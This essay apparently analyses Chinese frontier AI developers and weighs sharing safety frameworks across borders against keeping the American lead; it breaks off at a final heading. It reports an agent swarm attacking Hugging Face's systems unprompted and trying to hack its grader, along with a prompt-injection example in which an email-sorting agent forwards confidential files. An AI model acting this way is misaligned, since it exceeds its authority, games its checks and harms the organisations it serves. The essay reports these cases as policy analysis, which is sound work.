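# Chinese AI developers near the frontier and the case for sharing safety frameworks across borders

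## The Chinese developers and the terms of the dispute

Several Chinese companies build general-purpose AI models that come close to the best American ones. The most prominent are DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI, Z.ai and Tencent. A frontier model is one at or near the highest general capability available at a given date, and by most measures the Chinese companies trail that level by some months. Anyone can download many of their models, whereas OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their strongest models on servers that they or their partners run. These three American companies also publish safety frameworks, which are policies for dealing with the gravest dangers, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, or a system that people can no longer direct, correct or stop (loss of control). People who work on AI policy disagree about whether Western companies and governments should share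 these frameworks, and the know-how behind them, with Chinese developers.

### Using a model and holding its weights

A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it turns an input into an answer. Anyone who obtains the weights effectively has the model.

Holding a model's weights, rather than just using the model, is like having a film as a file rather than streaming it. A streaming company can check a viewer's age, see who watches what, and take the film down at any time. Someone with the file can watch it offline, recut it, and pass copies to friends, and the company cannot recall those copies.

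When someone types a question into DeepSeek's website, DeepSeek can filter the question, block the account or change the model overnight. Every closed model works this way. By contrast, a bank that downloads the weights of an open-weight model can run it on its own machines, keep its customers' data in-house and train the model further for its own purposes. A criminal group can do the same, and according to Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026), the filters that a developer puts around its online service do not necessarily come with a copy that runs elsewhere.

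A model with open weights can still be too large to run on a laptop. V4.1-Flash, which DeepSeek (2026) introduced in September, has 552 billion parameters, which fill more than 500 gigabytes of memory at one byte each. That is too much for most individuals but not for a medium-sized company or a cloud provider. Open weights also don't reveal how a developer made the model. Luong (2026) notes in *Two Loops* that most models called "open" are only open-weight, meaning that the developer publishes the parameters and keeps the rest private, such as the training data.

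### Owners, money and the state

American commentary often calls these companies "Chinese-backed", which can mean at least four things: private investors funded the company, the public holds shares through a stock exchange, a state fund or state-owned firm has invested, or the government directs what the company does. A company can fit one description without fitting the others, and the eight companies here differ a good deal.

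DeepSeek, in Hangzhou, is the best documented of the Chinese developers. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, held nearly 90 percent of it until June 2026, according to Mint's *DeepSeek becomes China's most valuable AI startup after over $7.4 billion fundraise*. That month DeepSeek raised about 51 billion yuan in its first funding round with outside investors. Liang contributed about 20 billion, the internet group Tencent about 10 billion and the battery maker CATL about 5 billion. Most investors had to pay into a partnership that Liang manages, which gave them no votes and locked up their money for five years. The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* reports that the one exception was China's national AI investment fund, which bought its stake directly and kept its votes. The fund had at one point planned to lead the round but contributed only around 2 percent of it.

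A second round in October raised 105.5 billion yuan, with about 27 percent from state investors. That figure comes from The Information, a technology news site, as cited by 杨 (2026) in *DeepSeek千亿融资细节曝光*. The investors included China Mobile, China Telecom and China Life. The new investors again received no votes, according to 郑 (2026) in *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？*, a Hangzhou news report that also confirms preparations for a listing in Shanghai. State money in DeepSeek therefore grew within five months from about one billion yuan to roughly 28 billion, while Liang kept formal control. But a company that needs chips, electricity and permission to list has reasons to listen to the government, whoever holds its shares.

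DeepSeek's current main model is V4.1-Flash, which it updated on 17 October. It is the smallest model in a new family, but DeepSeek reports that it outperforms the older, larger V4-Pro. DeepSeek has been routing V4-Pro's traffic to V4.1-Flash since September and plans to do so until it releases a V4.1-Pro. It offers the weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use and modify them, including commercially.

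Alibaba is a publicly traded e-commerce and cloud group that funds its Qwen team from a much larger business. It sells access to its best model, Qwen4-Max, but does not release the weights. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) reports that the model came out in November 2026 with 2.4 trillion parameters. Less than three weeks later, Alibaba released a smaller model as a free download, which TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) describes as a model for local use and coding. Luong counts more than 100,000 derivatives of Qwen models on Hugging Face, the site where developers share them.

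Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, plans to list in Hong Kong. Its flagship model, Kimi K3, is open-weight. The company has raised about $2 billion, according to Blaze Media's *Open-source AI is pitched as freedom. What's really in the box?* (2026), which is an opinion piece and not the strongest source.

Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, grew out of Tsinghua University, and its shares trade in Hong Kong. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department put it on the Entity List, which restricts what American firms may export to it. Its GLM models are open-weight, and GLM-5.2 was among the strongest such models in mid-2026. By September, Xiaomi was comparing its own new model with a successor, GLM-5.3.

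Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat and is also listed in Hong Kong, develops its own Hunyuan models, several of them open-weight. It has invested 20 billion yuan in DeepSeek over the two rounds.

Three other companies are sometimes mentioned. ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, produced the most downloaded model on Hugging Face in late 2025, a small video-captioning system that it adapted from an Alibaba model. MiniMax, a Shanghai company founded by former engineers of the surveillance firm SenseTime, raised $619 million when it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 and launched its M4 flagship in early December. The phone maker Xiaomi develops the MiMo models, including the open-weight MiMo-V2.6-Pro.

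These companies borrow from one another but compete hard for customers. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek pushes out 'faster, leaner' updated AI model* reports that shares of MiniMax, Z.ai and Alibaba fell sharply when DeepSeek launched V4.1-Flash at a steep discount. An agreement with one company would not bind the rest, and a lapse by one is weak evidence about another.

The remaining question is whether the state directs these developers. Luong's paper, written for a commission that advises the US Congress on the security implications of trade with China, describes broad state support for the whole industry. The State Council's "AI+" initiative of August 2025 sets targets for the use of AI across science, industry and public services. Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia have offered to cut cloud providers' power bills by as much as half. Local governments have put millions into open-source AI,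 and Beijing subsidises access to existing models. Luong leaves open whether the preference for open models is a real strategic choice or a way of coping with American limits on chip exports. Either way, support for the industry does not show that the government decides which models DeepSeek or Moonshot releases.

### From R1 to a release policy

Four dates recur throughout the argument.

- January 2025: DeepSeek releases R1, a model that works through intermediate steps before it answers. The weights are open, and performance comes close to that of American models in spite of the export limits.
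- April 2026: DeepSeek previews V4, at that point the largest open-weight model, which runs on chips from the Chinese company Huawei.
- 16 July 2026: Moonshot releases Kimi K3 and promises the weights for 27 July. In a text ranking by the evaluator Arena it finishes ahead of Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, at a price 40 percent lower, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead*.
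- 3 December 2026: DeepSeek publishes a policy under which it will withhold the weights of its most capable models unless it can document a sufficient margin of safety. It does not name any model that it intends to keep back.

Kimi K3 also revived a dispute over distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Engineers send the stronger model a very large number of questions, collect its answers, and train their own model to answer in much the same way, all without needing the stronger model's weights. Developers routinely distill their own models. DeepSeek, for example, distilled R1's reasoning into a set of smaller models, the smallest with 1.5 billion parameters.

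Distillation is more contentious when the model belongs to a competitor. Anthropic has accused Moonshot and other Chinese companies of harvesting millions of exchanges with its models, and in April the White House described copying on an "industrial scale". Beijing calls the accusations baseless, as DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) reports. Giulia Neaher, an analyst at the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, told DW that Kimi K3 owes much of its success to talent, infrastructure and resources. She also compared distillation to teaching pupils to pass tests, so high scores may overstate what the model has learned.

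How much distillation contributed matters to the policy question. If American companies managed to cut off access to their models' outputs, a company that relies on those outputs would fall behind, while one that can do most of the work itself would lose little.

### The parts of a safety framework

METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, has published several versions of a framework text. It gives a fair idea of what the frameworks shared by Western companies would usually contain. The example below covers cyberattacks.

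1. The developer names the severe risks that it will watch for. In this case the worry is that a model could help an attacker break into computer systems that the attacker could not have breached alone.
2. It tests for them. Testers might give the model a piece of software with hidden flaws and see whether it can find one and write a working attack.
3. It compares the results with capability thresholds that it fixed beforehand. A threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which stronger protections, or a halt, become due. The version of November 2025 by METR (2025) calls these levels "systemic risk tiers", and has the developer weigh the protections in place against the level it has measured.
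4. It adds protections, of two kinds. Safeguards stop the model from helping with harm: training it to refuse, filtering what goes in and comes out, or opening access in stages. Security measures keep the weights from thieves, for instance through encryption and limits on which employees can reach them. The version of August 2025 by METR (2025) spares models that are weaker than what is already on offer as open weights from the security requirement, presumably because a thief would gain nothing. What Chinese companies release can thus affect what an American company has to guard.
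5. It states when to stop. In the words of METR, work proceeds "only when risk is deemed acceptable". If the attack-writing ability crosses the threshold and the safeguards fail under testing, the developer holds the model back or halts its development.
6. It settles who decides. METR's text assigns responsibility for each risk within the organisation and requires independent verification for high-stakes decisions. DeepSeek's new policy gives one such decision to an internal ethics committee, according to Inc. Russia.

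Steps three and five matter most. A company can name risks and run tests for years without committing itself to anything, and a threshold that it may move when a model approaches it is a weak commitment. Law has begun to make these commitments somewhat firmer. METR's November version marks the provisions that come from SB 53, a California law on frontier AI, and quotes the European Union's code of practice, whose signatories promise to adopt a "state-of-the-art" framework.

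Some parts of a safety framework are also safer to share than others. A list of risks and a decision procedure contain almost nothing a competitor could misuse. A detailed set of cyberattack tests is riskier to share because it shows which abilities to look for and could help a developer train a model to have them.

### Three views

Supporters of sharing argue that Western developers should share their frameworks and safety methods with Chinese companies, because a dangerous model can do harm far from the country that built it. Those who want to keep the American lead argue that the United States should withhold help and restrict access to chips and model outputs, because the lead allows time for safety work and help could strengthen a rival. A third group argues that China's own regulation and open models, which outsiders can inspect and adapt, are a better basis for managing severe risks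 than policies that American companies wrote for themselves.

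## The case for sharing safety frameworks with Chinese developers

Spelled out, the argument for sharing has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Chinese models come within months of the frontier, so dangerous abilities will appear in them soon after they appear in American ones.
2. When a Chinese company releases such a model, above all as open weights, people in every country can use it or suffer from its use.
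3. Precautions at Western companies cannot contain a model that someone else built.
4. The author of a safety framework loses nothing when another developer copies it.
5. Therefore, those who have frameworks should help others to adopt them.

In a hypothetical case, an American company finds in testing that its newest model can guide an amateur through growing a dangerous virus. It trains the model to refuse, filters questions about pathogens and bans users who keep asking. Six months later, a Chinese company publishes the weights of a model with the same ability, which it never tested for. The American company's safeguards still work on its own model, but they can't stop someone who has downloaded the Chinese one from getting the same help.

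### What follows if a premise fails

If Chinese models fell several years behind, the argument would still hold but be less urgent. American developers would meet each danger first, and everyone else would have years to patch software or develop vaccines before a less careful company caught up. They don't have that much time now. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* puts Z.ai's GLM-5.2 only a few months behind OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in capability, and open models in general far behind in safety.

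If Chinese companies stopped releasing weights, they would keep control over how people use their models, as Alibaba does with Qwen4-Max. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight models, stresses that companies lose this control when they release weights. This complicates the case for sharing Western frameworks, because their filters and account monitoring do little once the weights are public. A company that publishes weights can mainly use a framework's pre-release tests and its rule for holding a model back.

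The argument depends most on the premise about containment. If it were false, Western governments could protect their own people without cooperation from anyone in China, and helping a competitor would be generosity rather than self-interest. The premise could prove false if limits on chip exports kept Chinese companies from training dangerous models at all. It could also prove false if defences improved so much that a dangerous model in the wrong hands could do little harm, for example because software makers could repair flaws within hours.

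A developer loses nothing by sharing the text of its safety framework, which is usually public anyway. Sharing the techniques behind it is riskier. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) compares these techniques to seatbelts and brakes, which could help Chinese organisations "drive faster and more dangerously". American officials had a similar fear about giving Pakistan permissive action links, the locks that prevent an unauthorised nuclear launch, because better control over its weapons might lead Pakistan to keep them at higher readiness. If sharing does carry this risk, supporters can still share the low-risk parts of a framework.

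The conclusion also depends on a premise missing from the list, that a developer who gets help will behave differently. This premise is the weakest part of the argument, because a company can quickly copy a framework and go on releasing models as before.

### From DeepSeek V3.2 to the Shanghai forum

The journalist Shakeel Hashim set out much of this reasoning in December 2025, when DeepSeek released V3.2. In Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*, he pointed out that the system card, the developer's description of the model, did not mention any pre-release safety tests. He acknowledged that DeepSeek might have run tests without disclosing them, but outsiders had no way to know. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026), DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and cyberattack skills without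 publishing the results.

Hashim did not think V3.2 was dangerous, but he worried that some later model would be, and that a developer who didn't test it would find out only after people had made copies. He gave the example of the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5. After its release, people discovered that it could produce child sexual abuse material, and withdrawing the model did not stop copies from circulating.

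Hashim called for international agreements on AI safety and security, but did not say that Western companies should share their frameworks. He also conceded that DeepSeek's silence strengthens the case for export controls, on the grounds that the United States should try to stop AI development in a country that won't act responsibly. The same facts can therefore support opposite policies, depending on whether one expects Chinese developers to respond to anything other than pressure.

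People in China also make this case. Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise that works on AI safety, held a forum on the subject at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. The speakers included Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner; Alondra Nelson, an American scholar; Zhou Bowen, who directs the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory; Xue Lan, who chairs China's national expert committee on AI governance; and Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy. According to Concordia AI, they discussed open weights, global governance and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

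Daily News' *2026 WAIC Opened with Focus on Global AI Co-development* (2026) reports that Bengio also proposed mandatory safety verification, standardised risk management and a fair distribution of the gains from AI at the conference. Mandatory verification goes well beyond sharing frameworks, because somebody must have the power to refuse a release. Sam Daws, an adviser to Oxford's AI governance programme, said in Global Times' *WAIC wraps up with $3.01 billion in expected deals* (2026) that some things need an international dimension and others "can be done only nationally". Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, puts more weight on international cooperation. Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance records his view that safety cannot come from isolation and needs open methods, shared standards and evaluations that others can repeat.

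Matt Sheehan and Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, offer evidence that Chinese officials already worry about the same dangers. Their 2025 paper, *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, examines guidance that a Chinese standards body issued in September 2025. The guidance warns that AI could spread knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and that open models make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones. Sheehan and Singer found its remedy for open models unsatisfying because it amounts to assessing more thoroughly how flaws spread from one model to the next. A safety framework could supply the procedure that the guidance lacks.

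A later piece by the Carnegie Endowment (2026) counts the exchange of testing approaches among the most valuable possible results of talks between the two countries, particularly for tests of whether a model can discover new pathogens or deliberately evade human control. Because such tests can also help a developer build the abilities they test for, the piece says the exchange should favour techniques that improve safety over those that improve capability.

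Concordia AI has made the case for sharing mostly by example. In July 2025, it and the Shanghai AI Laboratory published a framework with "yellow lines", which serve as early warnings, and "red lines", which mark unacceptable risk. The two Chinese organisations took the idea from Western companies and adapted it for Chinese developers. Supporters of sharing hope to see more such adaptations.

### Publishing, translating and working together

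In the weak version of sharing, Western developers publish their frameworks, translate them, and invite Chinese colleagues to conferences and drafting groups. Much of this already happens. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks, and anyone in Beijing can read them. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), which covers safe development and deployment, has a steering committee that includes Bengio, Xue, Yao, Brian Tse of Concordia AI, and Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, through which six American companies exchange information about risks. The weak version takes little effort, but more of it may not add much because so much is already in place.

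Governments can do something similar. Tech Policy Press's *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* endorses a proposal by Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, for official channels, nonbinding guidelines and limited exchange of information about incidents. In May 2026 the American and Chinese presidents agreed to start a government dialogue on AI. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) notes that the last official dialogue had taken place two years earlier.

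The strong version of this case is for active joint work. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends that each side share its testing protocols and methods of red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The exchange would cover a short list of risks, including cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and errors that could damage critical infrastructure. Castro (2025), in *China, US can compete and cooperate on AI*, goes further and suggests joint red-team exercises with strict protection of intellectual property. For instance, teams from OpenAI and Moonshot could run the same cyberattack tests on both companies' models in a third country and exchange only the scores.

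American and Chinese developers could learn from each other's failures. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* lists incidents from the summer of 2026 in which models acted outside the bounds of their tests. The incidents involved OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, as well as Moonshot's Kimi K3.

Joint work also faces legal uncertainty, which alone will deter some companies. The US Entity List, which includes Z.ai, does not forbid non-commercial contact, but *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025) notes that the exact boundaries are unclear for a technical subject like AI.

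The most ambitious proposal, from an article in Lawfare, is to form a joint laboratory from a leading American one and a leading Chinese one. The article argues that if the two countries only promised to share their best models, either could secretly build a better one and hand over the inferior version. Smaller projects have the same problem, since a company that agrees to exchange tests can keep its best ones to itself.

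### What American and Chinese documents have in common

Joint work is easier when both sides already understand a risk in the same way. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) looks for such common ground in 44 government and company documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American. It extracts 430 passages from the original-language texts and grades the overlap on each topic as strong, moderate or weak.

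Overlap between the two countries was strong on the topics least related to severe risks: user transparency, reliability, using AI to improve safety and bringing different interested parties together. It was moderate on dangerous capabilities, model evaluations, adversarial testing and external audits, and weak on risk assessments and information disclosure, both of which are central to a safety framework.

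Chemical weapons show what "moderate" means here. A government-affiliated Chinese institute included hazardous chemicals in its safety benchmark, but as a kind of forbidden content, in the same category as gambling and pornography, so an evaluator checks whether the model prints something it shouldn't. Under American policy, the test was whether a model makes it easier to build a weapon than it would be with the internet alone. A model could pass the content test and still be very good at teaching someone to build a weapon. To test for that, an evaluator might give two groups of volunteers a harmless stand-in for the dangerous task, let one group use the model, and compare how far each gets.

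The study is now dated. Siddiqui and colleagues collected their documents in April 2024, before DeepSeek released R1, and relied heavily on an executive order by President Biden that his successor has since rescinded. A Chinese standards committee had included chemical and biological weapons in one draft and removed them from the next. The guidance that Sheehan and Singer examined a year later covers them at some length, so the gap has probably narrowed, at least in written guidance.

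### The race to skip precautions

Hashim also makes an argument about incentives. If dangerous models are going to exist anyway, he asks, "why not release another?" An American company that expects its Chinese competitors to skip precautions has less reason to delay its own models, and a Chinese company can think the same about its American competitors.

A table with made-up numbers helps show when shared standards would make a difference. Each side starts with 10 points and loses 1 in delay and staff time if it takes precautions. If only one side skips them, it takes 4 points from the other in customers and influence. Each side that skips them also causes accidents and misuse that lower both sides' scores by 3 points.

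| | China takes precautions | China skips them |
|---|---|---|
| **US takes precautions** | US 9, China 9 | US 2, China 11 |
| **US skips them** | US 11, China 2 | US 4, China 4 |

If China takes precautions, the United States gets 9 points by taking them too and 11 by skipping them. If China skips them, the United States gets 2 points by taking them and 4 by skipping them. The United States scores higher by skipping precautions whatever China does, and China faces the same choice. In this prisoner's dilemma, both sides skip precautions and get 4 points each when they could have had 9.

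A shared framework makes precautions easier to take, but each side would still do better by skipping them. Even if precautions took no effort, a side that skipped them would get 11 points instead of 10 against a careful opponent, and 4 instead of 3 against a careless one.

Sharing can matter more by changing what each side believes about the danger. Suppose joint tests convince both sides that each careless side would lower everyone's score by 6 points instead of 3. Against a careful opponent, a side now scores 9 with precautions and 8 without them. Against a careless one, it scores −1 with precautions and −2 without them. Precautions are the better choice in both cases. This works only for dangers that also harm the side that causes them. AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* observes that both countries want humanity to survive, but that their interests diverge over relative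 gains and the distribution of power. A model that escapes human control threatens everyone, but a government may well see a model's skill at cyberattacks as an asset.

Customers can also change the outcome. If, with the original numbers, a side that skips precautions alone loses 3 points because buyers turn to its careful competitor, it gets 8 points instead of 11. If both skip, buyers have no careful competitor to turn to, and each side still gets 4. Taking precautions is then better when the other side does so too (9 points rather than 8), and skipping them is better when the other side skips (4 rather than 2). With these numbers, a side should take precautions if it thinks the chance that the other will do so is above two thirds. Shared standards can do the most good in this situation, because if both sides publish results from the same tests against the same thresholds, each has better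 grounds for trusting the other.

Repetition also helps, since companies release new models every few months. Suppose, in the original table, that a single lapse leads the other side to skip precautions from then on. The side that lapses gains 2 points once and loses 5 in every later round, which is a net gain only if it values each round at less than two sevenths of the one before. But this reasoning holds only if the first careless release isn't the catastrophic one and the other side notices the lapse. Outsiders can examine an open-weight model once it is out, but they can't see which tests its developer ran beforehand.

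Companies do seem to reason somewhat like this. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. Zhang and colleagues report that the company cited collective action problems, in which each party acts in its own interest and all end up worse off. But Anthropic also competes with OpenAI and Google, so an understanding with Chinese companies would have removed only part of the pressure. The table simplifies this by showing each country as a single player.

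Scientists from both countries have proposed matching commitments, perhaps for this reason. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) quotes a 2023 joint statement that called on leading developers to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. A company that did this alone would fall behind, but it would lose much less ground if its competitors did the same.

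### Do companies adopt frameworks because someone shared them?

A sceptic can accept all of this and still think that sharing achieves little, because companies write frameworks when customers or regulators want them. There is good evidence for this. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, twenty companies promised to publish frameworks, among them MiniMax, 01.ai and Z.ai. Zhang and colleagues found that eight of the twenty had not done so, including all three of these. They had examples to copy. California, by contrast, can fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its law, and a similar New York law, in force from January 2027, allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. A September 2026 column in Jewish World Review applies this lesson to China, arguing that Beijing should demand more from its own industry and that investors should push for the same.

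Proponents can reply that regulators need a source for their requirements. Anthropic published the first framework in 2023, other companies followed, and lawmakers in Europe and California then turned the practice into rules. Zhang and colleagues, most of whom work at Chinese universities, recommend that Chinese regulators also make frameworks compulsory for frontier developers. Chinese law divides emergency response into four phases, and they show that a framework fits the first two. In the prevention phase, a developer sets its thresholds and protections in advance, and in the monitoring phase, it tests its models against them. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States would. By this argument, sharing a framework with a Chinese standards committee may be more useful than sharing it with DeepSeek.

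At least one case of adoption doesn't fit the objection well. In 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory used Inspect, evaluation software from the UK AISI, to test Chinese and foreign models for severe risks. Elmgren and colleagues call such borrowing "organic diffusion of best practices". But the laboratory is a state-backed research institute, so its choice of software is weak evidence of what a company with investors and a launch date would do.

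Some proponents would rather use the commercial motive. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* proposes that developers show their own national authorities that their systems will not cross agreed red lines, and that countries make market access conditional on compliance. A Chinese company that wanted to sell in Europe would then have a reason to ask for help with its framework. The threat of losing market access is weaker against a company that gives its weights away, because people can download and use the model in a country where the company sells nothing.

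## The case for keeping the American lead and withholding help

Closing a market to careless developers puts mild pressure on them. Many people in Washington and the American AI industry favour the harsher approach of restricting access to chips and model outputs to protect the American lead.

Supporters of keeping the American lead don't all want it for the same purpose. President Trump opposes a slowdown and has said that "whoever wins AI wins" (Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants to use the lead for safety work. His argument matters more here because he shares many of the fears that make others favour sharing safety frameworks.

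### Slowing down by no more than the lead

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons why developers should slow down. The first is that since about the summer of 2026, AI systems have been doing more of the work of building their successors, and capabilities have grown much faster as a result. The second is an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face's computer systems, which nobody had told them to target, and tried to hack the program that graded their performance. Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

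His plan has three steps. First, each frontier company gives outside evaluators employee-level access, as Anthropic has already promised to do. Second, companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with help from governments where the law makes this difficult. Third, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones as far as possible, with attention to how to verify compliance.

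Competition from China limits the second step. If American companies are seven months ahead and delay their next models by ten months while Chinese companies carry on as before, the Chinese companies end up three months ahead. Amodei considers this a grave danger, in a passage quoted in *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026). He argues that the Chinese projects could lose control of their systems, and that even if they didn't, China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. He concludes that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead, and should therefore keep the lead "as large as possible". According to *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026), he would do this by denying China AI chips and the equipment for making them, cracking down on unauthorised distillation and tightening security at AI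 companies.

Amodei is more open to cooperation than this list suggests. In a CBS News interview, which Shultz cites, he said he thought the two countries could probably agree to ban the use of AI for making biological weapons. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he restates the third step as coordination with China on AI safety "while also holding the line on export controls", and welcomes a new hotline between the two governments for reporting incidents. He also says that part of Anthropic's purpose is for other companies to adopt the safety methods it publishes. He therefore disagrees with supporters of sharing mostly about chips and access to models, and much less about the text of a safety framework.

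Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he thinks Amodei skips the steps between a better model and military domination. Drones also require factories, minerals, engineers and supply chains, and a country can have the best model while its rival uses a slightly worse one more widely. He thinks a lead matters when it changes what one side can do to the other, for instance if China could break into American weapons systems and the United States could not detect or repel the attack. It is fair to ask Amodei to show how a lead would do this. Bauschard also complains that Amodei fears uncontrollable AI but assumes a Chinese system would obey Beijing. That is less fair, because Amodei presents loss of control and military domination as alternatives.

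### What the Chinese state could do with the models

*Red Lines* (Remler, 2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, makes a fuller security case. It assesses models from Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Tencent and Z.ai, and distinguishes two ways they endanger the United States.

One concern is that the Chinese state could use the companies' AI directly. A 2017 Chinese law requires all organisations and citizens to support intelligence work, and a policy called military-civil fusion aims to give the armed forces access to commercial advances. Remler concedes that practical obstacles slow the military's adoption of AI, but he thinks no Chinese company has the legal basis or the political room to refuse a request from the Communist Party. The possible uses he lists include cyberattacks, faster military decisions, surveillance, censorship, espionage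 and influence campaigns.

A safety framework offers little protection against any of this. A Chinese company could train its public model to refuse every criminal who asks for attack code and still have to give the security services a version without the refusals. Someone who worries mainly about the Chinese state therefore has good reason to doubt that sharing one helps.

The other danger is that Chinese models spread worldwide and users come to depend on them. Companies and public bodies abroad build their software around these cheap models, and switching later takes time and money, which gives Beijing leverage. They also take on any flaws or political slant in the models. Remler reports that agents built on DeepSeek's models were 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions. For example, an attacker could hide a command in an email to a company, and the agent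 that sorts the company's email could obey it and forward confidential files, even if neither the attacker nor the company has any connection with China. Sharing could help against this kind of attack, because better training and testing at DeepSeek would protect everyone who uses its models.

Remler makes six recommendations, mostly to help the American government learn more about Chinese AI. The Commerce Department would publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of each important Chinese release and a report on China's AI industry twice a year. It would also set testing practices for cloud companies that host models from untrusted developers. The government's cybersecurity agency would issue warnings, the Energy Department would run classified tests, and the State Department would meet allies every month. None of the six recommendations would tighten chip controls or end cooperation.

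Remler also wants officials to judge Chinese models by what they can do, regardless of how they compare with American ones. A model that can carry out a cyber campaign on its own threatens American infrastructure even if an American model is better at it. He warns that a focus on rankings makes people complacent when the gap grows and defeatist when it shrinks. This is in tension with Amodei's argument. Once a Chinese model can attack a hospital, a seven-month American lead protects the hospital only if somebody has used those months to find and repair the flaws in its software.

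### Chips, rented computing and model outputs

Export controls target advanced chips, the scarcest input to a frontier model. Training such a model takes a very large number of these chips. American rules restrict what Nvidia and others may sell to China, and restrictions on chipmaking equipment make it harder for Chinese manufacturers to fill the gap.

There is good evidence that Chinese developers are short of chips. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that the top American companies have about 16 times as much computing power for AI as the Chinese ones. Based on how capability has grown with computing power in the past, the institute would expect an advantage of this size to produce a lead of about 13 months, but it estimates that distillation cuts this lead by about six and a half months.

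Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* reports that China Daily, a state newspaper, considers the restrictions a failure and points to the success of DeepSeek and Kimi K3. Those models show that the controls have not kept Chinese companies far from the frontier, but the companies might have come closer with all the chips they wanted.

A Chinese company that can't buy the chips can rent time in a data centre abroad, for example in Malaysia, train its model there and copy the finished weights home without any chip entering China. The limits of late 2026 on renting chips abroad are meant to close this route. The 16 to 1 ratio in computing already includes what Chinese companies rent, so a cut would raise it. That ratio amounts to four doublings, so the 13-month American lead works out very roughly to three months per doubling. If the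 limits halved the computing available to Chinese companies, the lead would therefore grow by about three months, other things being equal. Models released in late 2026 don't yet show whether this is happening, because their developers secured the computing for them earlier.

Measures against distillation protect the outputs of American models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused Chinese companies of collecting about 16 million exchanges with its models. It said MiniMax had collected 13 million of them, mainly to gain the ability to write software with little supervision. In September it accused Alibaba of a campaign of 151 million exchanges, aimed at software engineering and long tasks, and Xiaomi of harvesting its customers' coding sessions. Anthropic competes with these companies, and Beijing has rejected such accusations as baseless. Shultz regards distillation as a commercial matter that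 Amodei has wrongly presented as a threat to national security.

Anthropic and OpenAI now hide most of the reasoning their models produce before answering, and use automatic filters to spot customers who seem to be collecting training data. ChinaTalk reports early results from both companies. Anthropic says the measures have reduced the data that distillers obtain by 90 to 99 percent. At OpenAI, the success rate of testers who tried to recover the hidden reasoning fell from 54 percent to less than 1 percent.

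These figures come from the companies themselves. Even a 90 percent cut may not be enough, because it would leave about 15 million exchanges from a campaign the size of Alibaba's, nearly as many as Anthropic counted in all the February campaigns together. There are also ways around the measures. Chinese resellers offer access to Claude, Anthropic's model, through foreign intermediaries, and some of them sell their customers' questions and answers as training data. Researchers have trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, an answer and a short summary, and other models improved a great deal when trained on the reconstructions.

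Hiding a model's reasoning works worst for programming. When a customer uses Claude to fix software, the customer's own computer edits the files and runs the tests, so the customer sees every action the model takes. A Chinese developer can record these actions, keep the attempts that pass the tests and train on them. ChinaTalk suspects that Chinese companies have borrowed the most in programming, which is also the ability that matters most for cyberattacks and for AI that builds better AI. Z.ai has reportedly delayed releases, but a chip shortage could explain that just as well as lost access to American models' outputs.

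Procurement bans, such as the order removing DeepSeek from US civilian agencies, have a narrower purpose. An agency that stops using DeepSeek no longer exposes its data to the company's servers or its software to flaws in the model. It also avoids the dependence that Remler describes. But the ban doesn't weaken DeepSeek's next model, and the company is unlikely to lose much revenue from agencies that could have downloaded its weights for free. Private organizations, such as hospitals, can still use the model.

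### A year or two against a lead of months

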